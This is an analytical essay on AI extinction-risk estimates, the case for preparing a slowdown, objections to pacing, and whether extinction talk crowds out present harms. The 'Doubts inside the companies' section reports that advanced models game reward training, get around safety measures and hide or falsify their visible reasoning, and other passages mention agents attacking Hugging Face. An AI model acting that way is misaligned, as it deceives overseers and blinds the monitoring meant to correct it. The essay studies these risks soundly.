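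This makes the number very different from the odds of a dice roll, which waiting wouldn't improve. Waiting might give researchers time to find out which theory is true or to make the dangerous one false. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a related objection to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. This is close to Nielsen's point about p(doom), and it implies that a chief executive like Amodei is partly responsible for the size of the risk.

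Finally, a speaker can give a number as a call to act. Coxon ended by asking his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because superintelligence was coming anyway, or call for different conditions. One sign of this use is that the speaker would recommend the same thing if the figure were 5% or 20%. The exact number then matters little, and the message is that the danger is too serious to go on as usual. A speaker can mean this sincerely and still have no method for telling 10% from 20%.

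Listeners tend to hear these odds as an accident rate instead. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company didn't know how to make it safe. People make this comparison because aircraft are the most familiar case of experts estimating the chance of sudden death. A 10% risk is a million times higher than the limit for AI that Huw Price borrowed from commercial aviation.

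The comparison is misleading because an accident rate is calculated from records, whereas Hubinger's 10% is his judgment about something that can happen only once. The 10% also covers everything the industry does in ten years, so it doesn't mean that one in ten model releases will kill everyone.

But if an aircraft's engineers couldn't say whether the chance of a crash was 1% or 50%, regulators would ground it until they could, and the public may reasonably want AI companies held to the same standard. That standard is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. First, passengers lose little when a new aircraft is grounded, because the old ones still fly, but holding back AI might delay cures that nothing else can provide. Second, nobody can opt out of an experiment with superhuman AI the way a nervous passenger can refuse to board. A company that refuses to build it doesn't protect even its own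 staff if a competitor goes ahead.

### Preparation as an option

The July statement is easier to assess than the extinction odds because people don't have to agree on the odds to judge it. The proposed preparation has *option value*, the worth of being able to act later, once more is known. Building the tools for a slowdown is worthwhile even for people who hope AI development won't have to slow down.

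Suppose preparation costs 1 unit, and that if a slowdown proves necessary, being prepared would avert half of a loss of 100. If *p* is the chance of needing it, preparation pays when

*p* × 50 > 1

or when *p* is more than 2%. A person who puts the chance at 10% expects to gain 5 units for the 1 they spend. Somebody who puts it at 1% expects to gain only half a unit and should save their money.

The 2% threshold holds only if preparation would avert half of the loss. For preparation to succeed, the tools have to work, governments have to use them in time and rivals have to comply. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, and meeting all three averts the entire loss, preparation averts 0.8³ of it on average, or about half. If rivals have only a 20% chance of complying, the share falls to about 13% and the threshold rises to nearly 8%. LeCun could therefore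 oppose the July proposal without contradicting himself, and so could someone who takes the danger very seriously but thinks China would never cooperate.

Suppose a slowdown forfeits another 10 units of benefits whenever it happens. People can prepare and then wait for a warning, or prepare and slow down at once. The table gives the expected gain from each choice, compared with doing nothing.

| | 1% chance of needing it | 10% chance | 50% chance |
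|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare and wait, if a warning always comes in time | −0.6 | 3 | 19 |
| Prepare and wait, if a warning comes in time half the time | −0.8 | 1 | 9 |
| Prepare and slow down at once | −10.5 | −6 | 14 |

At a 10% chance, preparing makes sense but slowing down immediately doesn't. At 50%, slowing down at once is better than waiting if warnings are unreliable, and worse if they always come. (The table leaves out false alarms, each of which would cost 10 units for nothing.)

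Irving argues for pausing now because he thinks disaster is very likely and expects the most important disagreements to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Someone who accepts his 50% estimate but expects clear warnings should prefer to prepare and wait. Amodei signed the July request, and by September he wanted to slow down, although nobody had yet built the tools to do so across the industry. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

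Gowers offers a simpler reason to prepare without settling the odds. He has joined the advisory panel of an institute that the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up to get mathematicians working on AI safety. Gowers writes that if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, but it falls to about 800,000 if he means a thousandth of an existing 10% risk. Either result would be well worth a few mathematicians' time, although nobody could measure whether they had achieved it.

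### Objections to pacing

A company that slows down alone may just fall behind. Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, make the same point about America and China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks major legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident. The risk of falling behind is a strong objection to slowing alone, but a weaker one to preparation, which is meant to let each side slow only if the other does. Coxon hopes that Chinese developers, who face the same technical problems, will see the value of slowing together.

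Coordinating a slowdown would still be difficult. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert says it could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Hopkins thinks it should be easier, because the most advanced developers are a few American companies that hire from the same pool of researchers. That would help those companies reach an agreement with each other, but it wouldn't help secure one with China. Even an agreement among American companies isn't as simple as Sacks suggested. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

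A promise to slow down also does little if nobody can check it. Amodei's evaluators are meant to do this checking inside companies, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. They would need something to measure, and in November Pachocki proposed *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text it has never seen, where lower is better. On a logarithmic version of the scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. More recent models have scored below 0.8, where Pachocki thinks transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) describes Pachocki's plan for companies to agree not to cross shared thresholds until safety monitoring catches up.

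A perplexity limit gives evaluators a single number to check, which is much better than a promise to be careful. But perplexity measures prediction, and developers also make models more capable by rewarding them for completing tasks, so a company might respect the limit and still build a more dangerous agent. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to pace AI at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on a method. Evaluators also can't inspect secret data centres in other countries.

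Others fear that pacing would protect whoever controls it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's essay gives Karpf some support, since Amodei promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader best. Government control would also be risky, because officials could exempt their military projects or punish a company they disliked.

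These are good reasons to decide who would control a slowdown before one is needed. A law could set the limits in public, stop companies from choosing their own evaluators, and expire unless legislators renewed it. In November Amodei went some way towards this by proposing principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Karpf could still object that the initial proposal came from the head of a leading company.

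The remaining objection is that people would die waiting for cures. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, feels this personally because his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The best length of a delay depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, as the previous section showed. Preparing for a slowdown doesn't delay any medicine, so the objection applies only once somebody uses the tools to slow AI development. A critic may reply that governments will use them too readily once they exist. That is a real risk if the trigger is public alarm rather than something an evaluator can measure.

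Amodei also argues that researchers could now make good use of the extra time from a slowdown. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and attack, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. No experiment has yet shown how much an extra year would reduce it.

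### Doubts inside the companies

By late November the argument had moved to unreleased models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release the strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

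The sources described two technical worries. The first is that training by reward teaches a model to do whatever scores well, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including getting around safety measures. The second is that developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people watching. If that is right, it weakens the case for waiting for a warning, because a deceptive model could conceal the evidence that would trigger a slowdown.

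Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

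Some employees want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through narrower products. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, since one of the models involved was still in internal testing. The policy would also leave a few companies in control of the most powerful AI, which was Karpf's worry.

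If the employees are right, their warning has come before the tools to act on it are ready. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Pachocki has suggested a way to measure progress, but the companies have not agreed on a limit or on who would enforce it.

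## Whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

The resignation at Anthropic put human extinction on the television news, and some people thought the coverage was itself harmful. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026) that people should worry about the apocalypse, but that attention to it was pushing aside problems already on their way. He wanted governments to find ways to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. His complaint is a version of the *distraction argument*, that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harm AI is already doing.

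### The case for a distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the company heads believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. Since the company heads hadn't, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan inferred that most signatories thought the danger was some way off. They said that AI was already worsening inequality and giving governments and companies new ways to limit people's freedom, and that a society that won't deal with these problems gives us little reason to expect it to deal with harder ones later.

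The inference about the signatories was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei, who signed the statement, has since called for a slowdown, and some employees of the leading companies want to stop training new models.

Lazar and colleagues' other main point is that the greatest dangers of technology have come from the people who control it. They argue that rules written to stop a future rogue AI could protect the companies that asked for them, and that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously could do the same damage as a rogue AI much sooner. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), arguing that a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, with investors putting in billions more after each warning.

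The argument also depends on attention and money being scarce. The computer scientist Mark Riedl said in 2023 that research funding and attention are limited, which implies that worrying about one thing leaves less for another. Legislatures have limited time too, so a month they spend on rogue AI can't be spent on biased hiring software.

### A factual claim and a moral one

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The argument has four premises: that such talk raises investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

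All of these premises are factual, but calling the shift in attention a "distraction" is also a moral judgement. A fire alarm takes people's attention away from a meeting, but nobody calls it a distraction if the building is on fire. Evidence about budgets and headlines can show whether attention moved, but not whether it should have. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could accept all four effects and still think the shift was right, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible would object to assigning even one official to it.

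Swoboda and colleagues test the factual claim that attention to extinction crowds out present harms, and find little support for it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives also dominated tobacco and energy policy while playing down the dangers. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from a model's training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

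One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check their evidence. The evidence shows that people haven't ignored present harms, but it doesn't rule out that those harms would have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Finding out requires comparing people who have heard the warnings with people who haven't.

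### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made that comparison in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Nobody took part twice.

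One group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The two political scientists had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Bold marks the changes that remain statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction about three would look true by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

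| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven changes in the table in ratings for immediate harm are also increases, though most could be due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen.

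The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051) and so deserves more notice than the article's title suggests. Study 3 used the same question with a larger sample and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that this result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and people rated every statement instead of one from each category. A small distraction effect on this measure is still possible.

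In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale didn't let them rate extinction far enough above other serious harms.

The experiment is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it can't show what months of such coverage would do. More importantly, a participant can give every danger a nine, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce or an editor with one front page has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves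 open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Newsrooms, legislatures and budgets

Evidence about institutions is weaker, because researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to hear about extinction. Most of the available evidence shows present harms getting more attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles about AI by the risks they covered. In North America, 50.9% covered societal risks and 6.7% covered existential ones. The existential share was higher in Europe, at 9.0%. These figures predate the headlines of September 2026, which may have changed the balance.

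American states pass many AI laws, so their legislation is a good place to look for crowding out. *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 such laws in 2025. Of these, 67 restricted deepfakes, and two, in California and New York, set safety rules for developers of the most powerful models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 more by 1 July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots. By October, Illinois had become the third state with a law on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

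Counting laws can mislead, since one bitterly contested safety bill may take more of a legislature's time than twenty bans on fake pornography. Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination have also suffered what Brennen calls a "near total collapse", and Colorado has cut back the law it passed in 2024. But Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, gives a cause other than attention to extinction: governors vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier wide-ranging bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry. California's governor had a similar objection to the catastrophic-risk bill he vetoed. People who worry about bias and people who worry about extinction have therefore lost bills to the same opposition, which gives them a reason to work together.

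Funding has grown for work on both present harms and extinction risk. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year programme by ten foundations in areas including work, education and democracy. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the programme's modest first joint grants, with $8 million for named organisations and $10 million for a later open call. In AI safety, the *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that one funder, Longview, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure.

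Work on extinction risk and work on present harms have largely different donors, so a grant for research on rogue AI seldom comes out of the Ford Foundation's budget. Crowding out is more likely where one body funds both, as a government research council might. The growth of private giving is not evidence of whether this happens.

Researchers are divided in much the same way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classified 95.4% of papers as not engaging with the other field. Open attacks were rare, though more common in ethics papers that mentioned safety (5.5%) than in safety papers that mentioned ethics (0.9%). This looks more like two fields ignoring each other than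 one taking over the other's work.

A narrow definition of "AI safety" could still crowd out attention to present harms, even though headlines about extinction apparently don't. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if the term came to mean only the prevention of catastrophes. Projects on present harms would automatically get lower priority, and experts on those harms would lose their place in political discussions of safety. If a government then set up an AI safety agency under that definition, it might exclude an expert on biased hiring software even though nobody had decided that bias was unimportant.

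### One table for both kinds of risk

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, think the dispute would puzzle anyone who manages risks for a living. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business may be unsustainable, and competent directors work on both without asking which is the real problem.

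The two philosophers suggest plotting every AI risk on one chart by likelihood and impact. As a first guess, they put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Effort should then be proportionate to each risk, and the responses should fit together. An organisation can tolerate a risk, treat it by making changes, transfer it to somebody else (for example through insurance), or terminate the activity that causes it. It could therefore acknowledge the risk of extinction and choose to tolerate it for now, which would at least give critics a stated decision to dispute.

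The chart needs estimates of likelihood, and people's estimates differ by factors of thousands. A single score for severity can also hide the worst outcomes. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave AI's dangerous capabilities an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and harm from false beliefs 3.44. But they put the chance of the harm becoming catastrophic within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false beliefs. A useful chart would list ordinary and catastrophic versions of the same risk separately.

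Some critics would refuse to make the comparison at all. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that choosing which risks to list is partly political. They also acknowledge that the linguist Emily Bender regards people who warn of extinction as "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. The method can help when people disagree about the size of a risk, but not much when they distrust each other's motives.

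### Limiting the claim on attention

An organisation can also keep its attention to extreme risks within set bounds, so that it doesn't forget them in a quiet year or let them crowd out other work in an alarming one. It can give them a fixed share of a budget, make one named person responsible for them, and decide in advance which dates or events will trigger a review of how much attention they get.

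In this invented example, a regional water authority spends $2 million a year managing AI risks. It uses AI to answer customers, decide who gets a discount on their bills, and recommend chemical doses at its treatment plants. The board reserves 10%, or $200,000, for catastrophic failures and leaves $1.8 million for present harms such as wrongly refused discounts. It divides its time the same way, giving catastrophic failures two of the 20 hours a year it spends discussing AI.

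A water authority can't align a superintelligence, so it spends the $200,000 on a yearly drill and on being able to run its plants by hand. Montana already has a similar requirement for operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure, who must review their policies every year and have a way to restore human control quickly, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

Suppose an AI-related disaster at the plants would cost $400 million and manual control would halve its probability. The spending then breaks even if the yearly chance of disaster is one in 1,000:

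½ × 0.001 × $400 million = $200,000

If manual control also saves $150,000 a year by shortening ordinary breakdowns, a chance of one in 4,000 is enough to justify it. A robust measure like this makes the argument over tail risks easier, because the ordinary savings cover most of its cost.

The deputy director of operations is responsible for the money and reports to the board. Without someone in that job, the work would probably be neglected in most months, then taken up by everyone in the week of a frightening interview. The board also agrees on when it will reconsider the 10%.

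| Date or event | When the board reviews the share |
|---|---|
| Every January | At that month's meeting |
| A supplier wants its AI to set chemical doses without an operator's approval | Before anyone signs the contract |
| A developer discloses that an AI system escaped its controls and attacked outsiders | Within 30 days |
| An audit finds that more than 2% of discount refusals were wrong | Within 30 days |

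The last event could move money towards present harms, so reviews can lower the share for catastrophes as well as raise it. Under these rules, OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face would have led to a review, but Coxon's resignation in September would not. New reporting laws should make such events easier to notice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes California's rule that developers report within 24 hours any incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Those reports go to state authorities, so the water authority would have to arrange to be sent the relevant ones.

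No theory establishes 10% as the right share. A national institute that tests AI models should spend far more of its budget on catastrophes, and a school district might reasonably spend almost nothing. A 10% share also won't satisfy anyone who expects extinction within a decade or who considers the idea a fantasy. But a fixed share lets the authority look for crowding out in its own records. If the board raises the share to 15% and customers then wait longer to have a wrongly refused discount corrected, it has some evidence that preparing for catastrophes is delaying those corrections, and it can decide whether to move the money back.
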